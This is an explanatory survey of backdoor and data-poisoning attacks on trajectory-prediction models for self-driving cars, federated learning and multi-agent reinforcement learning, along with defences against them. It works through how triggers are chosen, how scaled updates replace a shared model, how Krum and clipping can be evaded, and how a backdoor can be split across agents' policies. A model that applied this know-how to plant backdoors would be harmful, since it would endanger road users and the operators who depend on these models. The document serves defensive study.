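# Backdoor and poisoning attacks on multi-agent learning and on trajectory prediction for autonomous driving

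## How backdoors work, and how agents and driving models learn

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the resulting model behaves as an attacker wants. An attacker can use it to plant a backdoor, which is a learned link between an input pattern (the trigger) and an output or action the attacker chooses (the target behaviour). Without the trigger, a backdoored model works much like a clean model, which is the same kind of model trained without poisoned data. Researchers first planted backdoors in image classifiers, in 2017. They have since studied backdoors in groups of learned agents that act together, and in the models self-driving cars use to predict where other road users will go.

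### Fifty altered scenes

Suppose a company trains a forecasting model on 1,000 recorded traffic scenes. Each scene contains two seconds of movement by every vehicle in view, and the path that one of them, the target car, took next. In every scene the target car drives straight on. An attacker with access to the files alters 50 scenes, a poisoning rate (the share of altered samples) of 5%. In each of these, the attacker first makes a car behind the target car brake steadily from 10 metres per second to a stop, so that it covers 10 metres in the two seconds instead of 20. The attacker then replaces the target car's recorded future path with a right turn that ends 10 metres to the side.

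Training adjusts the model's parameters, written θ, in small steps that shrink the gap between forecast and recorded path. On the poisoned files it minimises

$$\sum_{\text{950 clean scenes}} L\big(F_\theta(x),\,y\big)\;+\sum_{\text{50 altered scenes}} L\big(F_\theta(x'),\,y'\big)$$

F is the model, x is a scene, y is the recorded path, and L is the loss, a number that grows with the gap between the predicted and recorded paths. The primes mark the attacker's versions. The procedure treats both sums the same way.

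The trigger's rarity matters a good deal. If nothing set the 50 scenes apart, a model that minimised squared error would shift every forecast half a metre to the right (50 × 10 ÷ 1,000), which would make it less accurate and give the attacker almost nothing. But the hard-braking car appears only in those 50 scenes. A model can therefore fit all 1,000 scenes by bending the forecast when a car brakes like that and keeping it straight otherwise, and training pushes the parameters towards that solution. The example simplifies an experiment in *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues, 2023), which found that triggers worked best when they relied on rare patterns in the data.

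Months later, the attacker drives near one of the company's cars and brakes in the same way behind a third vehicle, and the car wrongly predicts that the third vehicle will veer right. An innocent driver who braked like that would cause the same error. Such false activations are one reason attackers prefer unusual manoeuvres.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, had done the equivalent with photographs. They added copies of stop-sign pictures to the training set, each with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note pasted on the sign and the label changed to speed limit. The trained classifier labelled 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed limits. Its average accuracy on unaltered pictures was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a clean model. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the classifier labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence.

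A customer who tests such a model on held-out pictures will probably accept it, because those pictures contain no yellow squares. However, when the trigger was a picture of a bomb, average accuracy fell only from 90.0% to 87.1%, but accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a customer who checked each class separately might well have noticed.

Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of the traffic-sign models that fired only when the trigger was present. This helps to explain why the backdoor survived, in a weakened form, when the researchers kept a backdoored model's convolutional layers and retrained the rest on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The retrained model scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. A counterpart built from a clean model scored 72.7% and 70.2%.

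### Poisoning without a trigger, and attacks on finished models

Poisoning does not require a trigger. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), uses the term "availability poisoning" for attacks that degrade a model on all inputs. An attacker could do this by randomly scrambling the recorded futures in the company's files. Such attacks usually show up in ordinary performance figures because they affect every input.

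Backdoor poisoning affects only inputs that contain the trigger, so the attacker needs access to both the training data and, later, the model's input. Vassilev and colleagues note that no other attack in the literature requires both.

An evasion attacker takes a model that was trained without tampering and searches for a change to the input that makes the model fail, such as a slight swerve by a nearby car, computed to make the forecast wrong. Gu and colleagues compare such inputs to bugs in a model that nobody has sabotaged. The evasion attacker has to find an existing weakness, whereas a backdoor attacker chooses a convenient trigger and uses training to create the weakness. Gu and colleagues also expect backdoors to remain a threat even if evasion is solved, because neural networks are meant to recognise particular features and respond specially to them.

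An evasion attack and a triggered backdoor can look identical to an observer, because in both a car moves oddly and the forecast goes wrong. Running a clean model on the same input helps to tell them apart. If the clean model also fails, poisoning is probably not the cause.

### Ways for agents to learn together

Some of the systems under attack are agents, which act as well as predict. An observation is the information an agent receives about its surroundings at one moment. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. A reward is a numerical score for what happened, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time.

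When several agents learn together, the attacker may control the model, data or messages of one of them. How much of the system this compromised agent can affect depends on how the agents share the training. In the simplest arrangement, contributors pool their data and an operator trains a single model on all of it. An attacker who supplies 5% of the records can poison at most 5% of the training data. Gu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on pooled training, by Shen and others, in which poisoning 10% of the data made the shared model misclassify one class 99% of the time. That attack used no trigger, so the operator would probably have detected it by testing the model on a validation set.

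In federated learning the data stay with their owners. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the shared model on its own data and sends the resulting change in parameters to a server. The simplest server averages the changes:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_i$$

In a plain average over ten clients, each client's change counts for a tenth. A compromised client can undo this dilution by multiplying its change by ten, so that the average includes it at full strength. Vassilev and colleagues class such attacks as model poisoning because the attacker tampers with parameters directly. They add that most backdoors planted this way fade unless the compromised clients keep taking part in training.

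Agents can also exchange policies. Each agent learns from its own experience, sends its policy to its peers, and combines the policies it receives with its own. The peers do not receive the experience used to train a policy, so they cannot check that experience for altered observations or rewards.

Teams with a common goal often train centrally and then act separately. During training, the algorithm has access to the full state of the environment and evaluates the agents' actions jointly. Afterwards each agent chooses on the strength of its own observations and its memory of earlier ones. Fang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *BLAST*, an attack on teams of this sort, describe several algorithms that work this way. The simplest, VDN, estimates the value of a joint action as a sum of individual values:

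$$Q_{\text{tot}}(\tau, a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(\tau_i, a_i)$$

where τ is what the agents have observed so far and a their actions. Say agent 1 values advancing at 3 and waiting at 1, while agent 2 values advancing at 2 and waiting at 4. The best joint choice is for the first to advance and the second to wait, worth 7, and each agent finds its half simply by picking its own highest number. Another algorithm, QMIX, replaces the sum with a learned combination in which a higher value for one agent never lowers the team's.

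The arrangement works only while no agent's numbers have been tampered with. If an attacker retrains agent 2 so that a trigger makes advancing its top-ranked action, agent 1 still chooses as before, based on what it can observe, and the plan fails. Because the agents remember past observations, a trigger can also be a sequence of movements over several time steps, none of which looks odd by itself.

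### Forecasting where road users will go

Papers on driving use "agent" more loosely, for any road user, whether or not it learns. Trajectory prediction means forecasting where these road users will be over the next few seconds, based on their recent positions, given as pairs of coordinates seen from above, and a detailed map of the lanes. *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli, 2023) uses two public datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse, which both supply two seconds of history. On nuScenes, the model has to forecast six seconds at two annotated moments per second, or 12 future positions. On Argoverse, it has to forecast three seconds at ten samples per second, or 30 positions.

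A road user's past movement can be consistent with several future paths. Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, give the example of a car approaching a junction in a lane marked for both straight on and left. A single forecast would have to either pick one path, which might be wrong, or average the two, which gives a path no driver would take. Most modern methods therefore learn a probability distribution over future paths given the past positions and the surroundings, according to the survey *Trajectory Prediction Meets Large Language Models* (2025). In practice they output a fixed number of candidate paths, often with a confidence score for each. Some models forecast each road user separately, while others forecast them jointly, so that each candidate future contains a path for every road user. *From Marginal to Joint Predictions* (2025)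 defines the task in this joint form, with one confidence score per future.

The candidate forecasts then go to the planner, which chooses the car's own path. It rules out paths that would lead to a collision with the forecast ones and picks a safe path from the rest. A false forecast could make the car brake unnecessarily for a neighbour that isn't cutting in, or leave it unprepared when a neighbour it expected to drive on does something else. The amount of harm depends on the planner, so it can't be determined by an experiment that measures only forecasts.

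### Errors in metres, and the best of k

Two measures dominate. For a forecast of T steps, the average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between predicted and actual positions, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t\rVert_2 \qquad\qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat{p}_T - p_T\rVert_2$$

Take a car that drives straight on at 5 metres per step, and a forecast that has it slowing down and drifting sideways:

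| Step | Actual position (m) | Predicted position (m) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 0) | (5, 1) | 1 |
| 2 | (10, 0) | (10, 2) | 2 |
| 3 | (15, 0) | (12, 4) | 5 |

The last distance is 5 metres, the long side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4 metres. ADE is (1 + 2 + 5) ÷ 3, or about 2.7 metres, and FDE is 5 metres. FDE is usually larger because errors tend to build up along the path. A benchmark reports the mean of each figure over all its test cases.

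When a model predicts several candidate paths, researchers usually score only the one closest to what actually happened. These scores are called minADE and minFDE, with the number of candidates, k, as a subscript. *CAMNet* (2025), a paper on forecasting using messages that vehicles broadcast, reports results for one path and for the best of six. Suppose the model in the example also predicts a second path that is off by 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres. Its ADE is 1 metre and its FDE is 1.5, so with k = 2 the reported errors drop from 2.7 and 5 metres to 1 and 1.5, even though the first path is no better. Adding a third path could lower the errors further but could not raise them.

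Scoring only the best of k predicted paths is reasonable in one respect, because a model that correctly allows for a left turn should not be penalized when the driver goes straight. But choosing the best path requires knowing the outcome, which a planner on the road does not know. The score also does not account for the model's confidence in each path. *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) warns that the bias grows with k, and that a model can reach deceptively low errors just by producing many samples.

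Best-of-five error, which scores only the predicted path closest to the true one, can hide a backdoor. Suppose a model predicts five paths for a car that drives straight on, and four of them follow the attacker's right turn while one runs straight. The error is close to zero, but the planner receives four false warnings. Messaoud and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen on inputs without the trigger. If the backdoor disturbs only the paths that are not closest to the true one, the results on clean data stay the same. They offer this as a likely explanation and leave the detailed test to later work.

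### What the attacker controls

Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities an attacker may have: control of training data, model parameters, inputs after deployment, labels, and source code, and the ability to query the model. The attackers in the backdoor studies mentioned so far have quite different combinations of these capabilities.

| Study | Tampers with | Has to leave alone | Delivers the trigger by |
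|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | The whole training process | The network's architecture | A sticker on a road sign |
| Pourkeshavarz and colleagues | A small number of training scenes | The victim's model and its training | A car on the road |
| Messaoud and colleagues | A share of training scenes, recorded futures included | The loss, the training procedure and the final model | A car on the road |
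| Fang and colleagues | One agent's observations and rewards, during retraining | The network's structure | A moving unit or vehicle near that agent |

Labels are the correct answers that accompany training examples. In image classification, people assign them. In trajectory prediction, the label is what the car did next, so an attacker must either edit the recording or arrange for a false future that looks right in its scene. Reinforcement learning has no labels, and rewards fill much of their role. If an attacker raises the reward for a harmful action whenever the trigger is present, the policy learns that action. An attacker who controls a whole agent can take as long as needed to train it this way before handing it to the team.

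The trigger has to be a manoeuvre that a real vehicle can perform on the road, preferably without endangering the attacker. The false path could in principle be unrealistic, since no car has to drive it, but Messaoud and colleagues keep it roughly drivable so that it does not stand out in the data.

How much an attacker knows about the victim's model is separate from how much they control. An attacker who wants to optimise the poisoned samples needs a model to optimise them against, but may know nothing about the victim's. They can instead train a surrogate model on similar data, design the attack on it, and rely on the attack also working on the victim's model. In all their main experiments, Pourkeshavarz and colleagues use a surrogate that differs from the victim model. Messaoud and colleagues define their triggers by hand, so they need no surrogate.

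It is less clear whether attackers can get this kind of access outside the laboratory. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because it requires some control over training. The real incidents they list involved Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Google's spam filter and a malware-scanning service, which all kept learning from whatever the public sent in, but no vehicles or teams of agents.

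### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Two percentages describe a backdoor in a classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the backdoored model labels correctly. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs with the trigger that receive the attacker's label. The classifier with the yellow square thus has a clean accuracy of 89.3% and an attack success rate of 90.3%. An attacker wants both to be high, but in experiments with handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found that a larger share of poisoned images made the backdoor more reliable and ordinary recognition worse.

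Even here, the backdoored model must be compared with the clean one, because a trigger can do damage on its own. In another of the traffic-sign experiments, the attacker only needed the model to give a wrong label, whichever one it was. The yellow square cut the backdoored model's accuracy to 1.3%, but it also cut the clean model's from 90.0% to 82.0%. The clean model's accuracy fell because the sticker covered part of the sign, not because of poisoning.

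Neither percentage applies directly to a predicted path, because a forecast is off by some number of metres rather than simply right or wrong, and researchers must decide how large an error counts as a failure. They must also choose whether to measure from the path the car really took or the path the attacker wanted. If the trigger sends the forecast left when the attacker wanted it to go right, the forecast is far from the true path and the planner may well react badly, but the target behaviour never appeared. A success rate based on distance from the true path would count this as a success, while one based on closeness to the attacker's path would not. When the model predicts several candidate paths, researchers must also decide whether the attack has to bend one of them or all of them. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues count a forecast as a failure if its error exceeds the clean model's by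 more than a fixed distance, and Messaoud and colleagues report the errors in metres.

Team rewards raise different problems. A reward accumulates over a whole episode, its scale depends on the game, and no single step has a correct action to compare against. A team can lose through bad luck, or win even though one member misbehaved when the trigger appeared. Fang and colleagues therefore report how much the team's ordinary performance shifts alongside their attack success rate. The same shift means something different in a game that a clean team nearly always wins than in one it wins half the time.

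## Poisoning a model trained by many contributors

When many people train one model, each has only a small influence on it. Two older lines of research, which used image classifiers or next-word predictors, tested whether this protects the model from a backdoor. It did not in federated learning, where a single participant out of 100 could backdoor the shared model in one round. When many attackers poisoned the same pooled dataset without coordinating, most failed because their attacks interfered with each other.

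### Replacing the shared model in one round

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, studied federated learning with a server that picks m of the n participants at random in each round. With G for the current shared model and Lᵢ for participant i's locally trained copy, the server computes

$$G_{\text{new}} = G + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(L_i - G)$$

The operator chooses the step size η. Setting η to n/m gives a plain average of the local models. The image experiment used n = 100, m = 10 and η = 1, so each update had a weight of 1/100, rather than the 1/10 it would have in a plain average.

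A poisoned update sent in as it is therefore has a hundredth of its intended effect, and later rounds of honest training soon erase it. As with the plain average described earlier, the attacker can multiply the update to make up for this, and the formula gives the right factor. Let X be the backdoored model that should become the new shared model. Setting the left side of the formula to X and solving for the attacker's own submission gives

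$$L_{\text{attacker}} = G + \frac{n}{\eta}(X - G) - \sum_{\text{honest}}(L_i - G) \;\approx\; G + \frac{n}{\eta}(X - G)$$

The attacker can't observe the honest updates, so the last step drops them. This introduces little error once training has nearly converged, because by then the honest updates mostly reflect quirks of each participant's data and roughly cancel out. The attacker therefore multiplies the desired change by n/η, which is 100 here.

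For example, a parameter might be 2.00 in the shared model and 2.30 in the backdoored one. If the attacker sends the difference of 0.30, the server divides it by 100 and the parameter moves only to 2.003. If the attacker sends 30 instead, the division yields 0.30. If the nine honest updates add up to 0.2, they contribute another 0.002, and the parameter ends up at 2.302, very close to the attacker's target of 2.30. Early in training, the honest updates are larger and tend to agree, which is why backdoors planted then disappeared quickly. The attacker doesn't need to know n or η, and can raise the multiplier each round until the backdoor works.

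The image experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker wanted the model to label certain cars as birds: green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of a vertically striped wall. Such photographs already exist in the collection, so nobody has to alter a picture to activate the backdoor. But any green car activates it, even without the attacker's involvement.

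One attacker, selected in one round, immediately raised the share of these cars labelled as birds to almost 100%. Accuracy on the main task did not suffer, and the backdoor then faded gradually. Ordinary data poisoning by the same attacker did not plant a backdoor. However, the test of attack success was narrow because it used 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of just three photographs for each kind of car.

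Bagdasaryan and colleagues also attacked a next-word predictor trained on posts by 83,293 Reddit users, trying to make it complete a chosen sentence with a chosen word, such as a brand name. A single attacker planted ten of these backdoors at once. Each worked at least 90% of the time, and main-task accuracy fell by less than 1%, though accuracy on this task is only about 20% at best. With repeated attacks, eight compromised users were enough for an average success rate of 50%. Data poisoning needed far more, but the paper gives the number as 400 users in one place and 2.5% of users, or about 2,000, in another.

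### Where clipping and robust averaging fail

An update a hundred times larger than normal should be easy to stop. One way is to clip it, which means shrinking any update Δ whose length exceeds a bound S:

$$\Delta' = \Delta \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{S}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}\right)$$

(This differs from gradient clipping, which a model's own trainer uses to limit each training step.) In the example above, a bound of 0.5 cuts the attacker's update from 30 to 0.5, so it moves the parameter by 0.005. The attacker now needs 60 such updates to move the parameter by 0.30, and more if honest participants pull it back. Clipping slows the attack or forces the attacker to control more participants, but doesn't prevent it.

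Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested clipping combined with random noise on the word predictor, with 1,000 participants per round. The server has to send the clipping bound to every participant, so the attacker could scale each update to just below it. An attacker with 50 of the 1,000 participants still succeeded with some of the ten trigger sentences, but five others required larger updates than the bound allowed. Tighter bounds and stronger noise defeated the attack but made the model much worse at predicting ordinary words.

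Robust averaging replaces the mean with a statistic less sensitive to outliers. For each parameter, a server can take the median of the submitted values or a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values before averaging. If nine updates are small and one is 30, the median is small and model replacement fails. However, honest participants with unusual data also submit outliers, and the median ignores much of what they contribute. In a word predictor trained without any attacker, switching to the median cut accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2%.

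Krum, another robust rule, adopts the one submission that lies closest to its neighbours. This can help an attacker. Suppose five honest participants submit changes of −6, −3, 2, 5 and 9 to a parameter, and two attackers submit 0 and 0.1. When Krum is set to tolerate two attackers, it scores each submission by adding up the distances to its three nearest neighbours, and the lowest score wins. Both attackers score 5.1, and the best honest submission, 2, scores 6.9. Krum therefore picks an attacker's update, which becomes the new model without averaging, so the attacker doesn't need to scale it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that real updates were scattered enough for this to work when the attacker controlled a tiny fraction of 1,000 participants.

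More recent tests make robust averaging look even weaker. In *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, the median and trimmed mean do better against a single scaled update, which stands out, than against poisoned updates submitted over many rounds. None of the robust averaging rules in the benchmark reliably stopped attacks that optimise the trigger. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as less realistic in practice than gradual poisoning, so the rules seem to work best against the attack that defenders are less likely to face.

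According to *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which defence works depends on the distance between the average malicious update and the average honest one. Outlier detection and robust averaging work well when the distance is large. When it is small, the malicious update gets past them but plants only a weak backdoor, which the server can remove by briefly retraining the model on clean data. An attacker who knows that the server uses only one of these two kinds of defence can aim for a distance at which it fails.

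To test this, Fenaux and colleagues gave their attacker advantages that included knowledge of the defence's settings and all the honest updates in each round. The attacker broke 13 existing defences, including Krum, with at most four of the 20 clients compromised and sometimes only one. Three combinations of outlier filtering and retraining, including Krum followed by retraining, survived every attack in the study. These combinations require the server to have its own clean data, such as 2,000 images (4% of the training set) in a CIFAR-10 experiment. The same people designed the combinations and the strongest attack on them, so independent attackers may still find a weakness.

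Other recent defences try not to discard honest contributions. *FedSurrogate* (2026) keeps most of a suspected client's model and replaces only the layers likely to contain the backdoor with those of a similar client that the server trusts. *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that its defence cut attack success on CIFAR-10 from 97.04% to 2.21%, while main-task accuracy rose from 78.51% to 82.41%. Those figures are for BadNets, a fixed-trigger attack that is an easier test than one adapted to the defence.

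Filtering out suspicious updates can also conflict with privacy. Many federated systems are meant to use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates, so the server can't compare or filter individual ones.

### Federated learning in cars

In *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Garg, Jönsson and colleagues (2024) applied these attacks to a task they call vehicle trajectory prediction. Their model uses a single camera image to predict the car's own path as 17 points ahead of it, rather than forecasting the paths of other road users from their past positions. The researchers divided about 72,000 training images from the Zenseact Open Dataset, recorded in 14 European countries, among 40 simulated vehicles, four of them malicious. The server picked ten vehicles in each of 30 rounds, so a round could include zero to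 four attackers.

Garg and colleagues named their backdoor the Off-Track Attack and used a red square as its trigger. The malicious vehicles pasted the square into some of their images and altered the recorded path that went with them. In different tests, the altered path turned at the end, ran straight or zigzagged. The square worked best in the centre of the image, but the researchers considered that unrealistic and put it at random positions instead. The square's colour made no difference, but the attack weakened once the square was only about 5% of the image's height.

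They conclude that common defences largely fail to stop the attack. To measure its success, they added the square to test images and left the true paths unchanged. This measures how far the trigger pushes predictions off the true path, but not whether the predictions follow the attacker's path. They also added the squares digitally, so the experiment doesn't establish that a real object on the road would work as a trigger.

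The same study tested attacks without a trigger, including a new one called FLStealth. In FLStealth, each malicious vehicle trains an honest model and a harmful one. The harmful model learns to make large errors while keeping its parameters close to the honest model's. The table gives the shared model's average test loss over the last ten rounds, where lower is better.

| Server's defence | No attack | FLStealth |
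|---|---|---|
| None | 3.114 | 342 billion |
| Krum | 3.564 | 5.423 |
| Trimmed mean | 3.158 | 3.26 million |
| Loss Defence | 3.027 | 3.025 |

Loss Defence removes the vehicles whose updates most increase the error on test images held by the server. This works against FLStealth because a model that has become useless makes errors on ordinary images. It doesn't catch backdoors, because a backdoored model performs normally on those images. The conditions also favoured the defences, because the server knew how many vehicles were malicious and the researchers divided the images at random. Random division makes honest updates more alike than they would be if some cars drove in snow and others in city traffic.

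Work from 2025 and 2026 has extended the threat to other parts of driving:

- *FedWM-Guard* (2026) deals with world models, which predict how a whole scene will evolve so that a planner can try out actions in advance. Its threat model includes a trigger that makes an obstacle vanish, shift or wrongly slow down several steps into the prediction. Forecasts over short horizons stay accurate, so a server that only checks those would miss the attack.
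- *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers driving agents whose policies a server combines. One of the attacks it covers hides a second policy inside an agent's local model and leaves performance on other tasks strong, which makes the tampering hard to detect when the server merges the models.
- *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2025) is about detecting threats to a vehicle network rather than about driving. When a vehicle trained alone, poisoning less than 10% of its data brought attack success to 90%. Training together with other vehicles made the models more resistant.

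Garg and colleagues come closest to testing a poisoning attack on federated trajectory prediction. Their trigger is a red square, whereas a model that forecasts the motion of other cars would need a movement as the trigger. It is still unclear how well the attack would carry over to such models.

### Attackers who get in each other's way

The attackers described so far worked alone or as a team. Datta and Shadbolt (2022), in *Backdoors Stuck At The Frontdoor*, studied several attackers who poison one dataset independently. Each attacker contributes images to a common pool. Some of these images carry the attacker's own trigger, a pattern of randomly coloured pixels, and the label the attacker wants. A defender then trains a single image classifier on the whole pool. Datta and Shadbolt tested 1 and 100 attackers on four datasets, two of digits and two of everyday objects, each with ten classes.

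| Dataset | Attack success, 1 attacker | Mean attack success, 100 attackers | Validation accuracy, 1 attacker | Validation accuracy, 100 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 100.0% | 27.5% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| SVHN (digits) | 98.1% | 12.3% | 92.1% | 91.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 89.8% | 12.1% | 84.5% | 84.6% |
| STL-10 (objects) | 100.0% | 12.6% | 95.4% | 71.9% |

They call this fall in success the backfiring effect. With ten classes, a model that guesses at random gives an attacker's label 10% of the time, and three of the four averages are close to that. They attribute the effect to the many similar-looking random patterns with conflicting labels in the pool. Such a pattern gives the model little information about which label to choose, so its answer becomes close to random.

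The accuracy columns do not measure clean-task performance alone, because the validation set includes poisoned images with the attackers' labels. Datta and Shadbolt describe the drop on STL-10 as slight, but it is more than 23 percentage points. An earlier paper, *Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In* (Datta, Martinovic and colleagues, 2021), measured accuracy on clean images and found that going from 1 to 100 attackers lowered it from 96.1% to 68.1% on MNIST and from 92.6% to 74.5% on CIFAR-10.

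The attackers' combined share of the pool is fixed, so each one's share shrinks as their number grows. If N attackers supply 90% of the pool and each poisons a fraction p of their own contribution, each attacker's poisoning rate across the whole pool is 0.9 × p ÷ N. With p at 0.55, this is 49.5% for a lone attacker and about 0.5% for each of a hundred. Some of the fall in success could be due to this lower rate per attacker.

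*Low-Loss Subspace Compression for Clean Gains against Multi-Agent Backdoor Attacks* (Datta and Shadbolt, 2022) reports figures that allow a fairer comparison between one attacker and several. A lone attacker who poisons a tenth of their contribution poisons 9% of the pooled data, the same share as each of ten attackers who poison everything they contribute. With triggers that covered about 40% of the pixels, the lone attacker succeeded 65.4% of the time and the ten averaged 16.9%. This suggests that the attackers interfere with each other, although the ten together poisoned 90% of the data, which is an extreme case.

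Backfiring also has exceptions. In the 2021 experiments, five attackers on MNIST had success rates between 5% and 13.3%. When one of them doubled its poisoning rate and used a denser trigger, its success rate rose to 98.3%. When all five made the same changes more aggressively, each attacker's success rate fell to about 3%.

Coordination can also help attackers. In *Backdoors Stuck At The Frontdoor*, a hundred attackers who chose the same target label succeeded 99.8% of the time on average. Their triggers were dense enough to overlap, so together they resembled a single attacker with half the dataset. With triggers designed to have nothing in common, the same hundred attackers succeeded only 23.8% of the time. However, attacks that share a label are easier to defend against. In a test with five attackers, a standard defence that trains the model on extra triggered images reduced success from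 around 90% or more to between 12.9% and 51.7%. Some defences designed for a single attacker, though, weakened the backfiring effect and raised the attackers' overall success.

Later research on this question in federated learning has had mixed results. *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) reports that independent attackers, each with their own trigger and target class, succeeded both in one round and over several. *Infighting in the Dark* (2024) finds that such attackers conflict even when they use different attack methods, and proposes an attack designed to overcome this. *Act in Collusion* (2024) measures the directions of malicious updates with different targets and finds that every pair partly opposed each other, so the shared model could not keep all the backdoors. It proposes that the attackers coordinate to avoid this. A defender who relies on attackers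 interfering with each other is therefore assuming that they don't know about these methods.

### Defences that use the interference

Datta, Martinovic and colleagues based two defences on backfiring. In agent augmentation, the defender simulates many extra attackers by adding random triggers to 60% of their own images while keeping the correct labels, so the model learns to ignore such patterns. In agent indexing, the defender trains a separate model for each contributor, using everyone's data except that contributor's. When a contributor later submits an image, the defender runs it through the model trained without their data.

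The table gives results on CIFAR-10, with mean attack success first and accuracy on clean images in brackets.

| Attackers | No defence | Agent augmentation | Agent indexing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% (92.6%) | 7.4% (78.9%) | 4.5% (87.6%) |
| 2 | 45.4% (89.4%) | 7.7% (77.4%) | 7.4% (86.5%) |
| 10 | 12.7% (79.2%) | 5.2% (76.2%) | 2.1% (85.3%) |
| 100 | 9.3% (74.5%) | 3.1% (71.0%) | 2.2% (82.1%) |

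Augmentation is effective against one attacker but lowers clean accuracy by almost 14 points. It adds little against a hundred attackers, because they interfere with one another so much that their attacks mostly fail anyway. Indexing is better than augmentation at both stopping attacks and preserving clean accuracy, and with ten or more attackers its clean accuracy is higher than the undefended model's.

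Datta and Shadbolt point out in *Low-Loss Subspace Compression* that a model answering at random when it encounters a trigger has a low attack success rate, but also gets the right answer only about 10% of the time. They propose a third defence, agent subspace, to recover the correct answers. It trains one set of parameters per contributor, as in indexing, and adds a penalty that keeps the sets close together. The defender can then use a set of parameters in the middle, or combine the answers from many sets sampled between the contributors' sets. For simplified models, Datta and Shadbolt argue mathematically that these intermediate parameters should favour the correct label over the attacker's.

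Indexing would be hard to use on the road. It requires the defender to know who is submitting each input, but in driving the input comes from the victim's own sensors while the attacker is in another vehicle, so the defender could not identify whose data to leave out. Indexing also fails if two attackers share a trigger and a target, because a model that leaves out one attacker's data still includes the other's poison.

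## A backdoor divided among agents that exchange policies

Attackers who poison the same dataset independently tend to interfere with each other, but they might do better by dividing the work. In *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, Gao, Zou and colleagues (2024) propose Co-Trojan, an attack in which several malicious agents each hide one part of a backdoor in their own policy. An honest agent that learns from all of them should acquire the whole backdoor. They argue, but did not test, that this is harder to detect than one agent sharing a complete backdoor. The attack appears to work in two video games, but their theorem guarantees much less than it seems to.

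### Half an obstacle each

The paper opens with a maze in which agents look for the shortest route and share their policies. In the single-attacker version, the attacker trains in a maze where an obstacle appears on the shortest route whenever the player comes near. It learns to take a longer route and shares that policy. An honest agent that learns from the shared policy also takes the longer route, even though its own maze has no obstacle.

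Such a policy looks suspicious because it avoids the best route for no visible reason. In the cooperative version, two attackers each train with half of the obstacle. Neither half blocks the route, so both policies stay close to an honest agent's policy. An honest agent that learns from both still takes the longer route.

Two policies that each use the short route can combine into one that avoids it. To see how this could happen, suppose the route has two lanes, each attacker has learned that a different lane is blocked, and agents combine policies by averaging the probability of each action.

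| Policy | Left lane | Right lane | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Attacker 2 | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Average of both attackers | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Average of both attackers and two honest agents | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Each attacker prefers a lane, but an agent that averages their policies and picks the most likely action takes the detour. If one attacker drops out, the agent takes the other's preferred lane. Adding two honest agents who split evenly between the lanes also defeats the attack, so whether it works depends on how many honest policies go into the average.

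The maze doesn't show a true backdoor, however, because the honest agent takes the detour in an ordinary maze, without any trigger.

### Dividing the trigger

In the formal version, each agent first trains in its own environment to maximise its expected total reward,

$$V^{\pi_i} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

where s is the state, a is the action, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agents then share their policies, and each agent averages them:

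$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\pi_i(a\mid s)$$

This averages action probabilities, whereas a federated server averages parameters. Each agent continues training from the result, and the cycle repeats.

Gao and colleagues take their definition of a trigger from *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). The attacker adds a perturbation f to the agent's observation, so the agent acts on s + f while the environment continues from the true state s.

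The perturbation has to be something that ordinary play doesn't produce. Bharti and colleagues define a "safe subspace", E, as the directions in which the states visited by a well-trained agent vary most. The trigger must lie entirely in the remaining directions, E⊥, where ordinary states vary little or not at all. In a boxing game, for example, the agent observes 32 numbers from the game's memory, one of which is always zero in normal play. Setting that number to 255 is a trigger in E⊥, and the attacker can train any response to it without changing how the agent normally plays.

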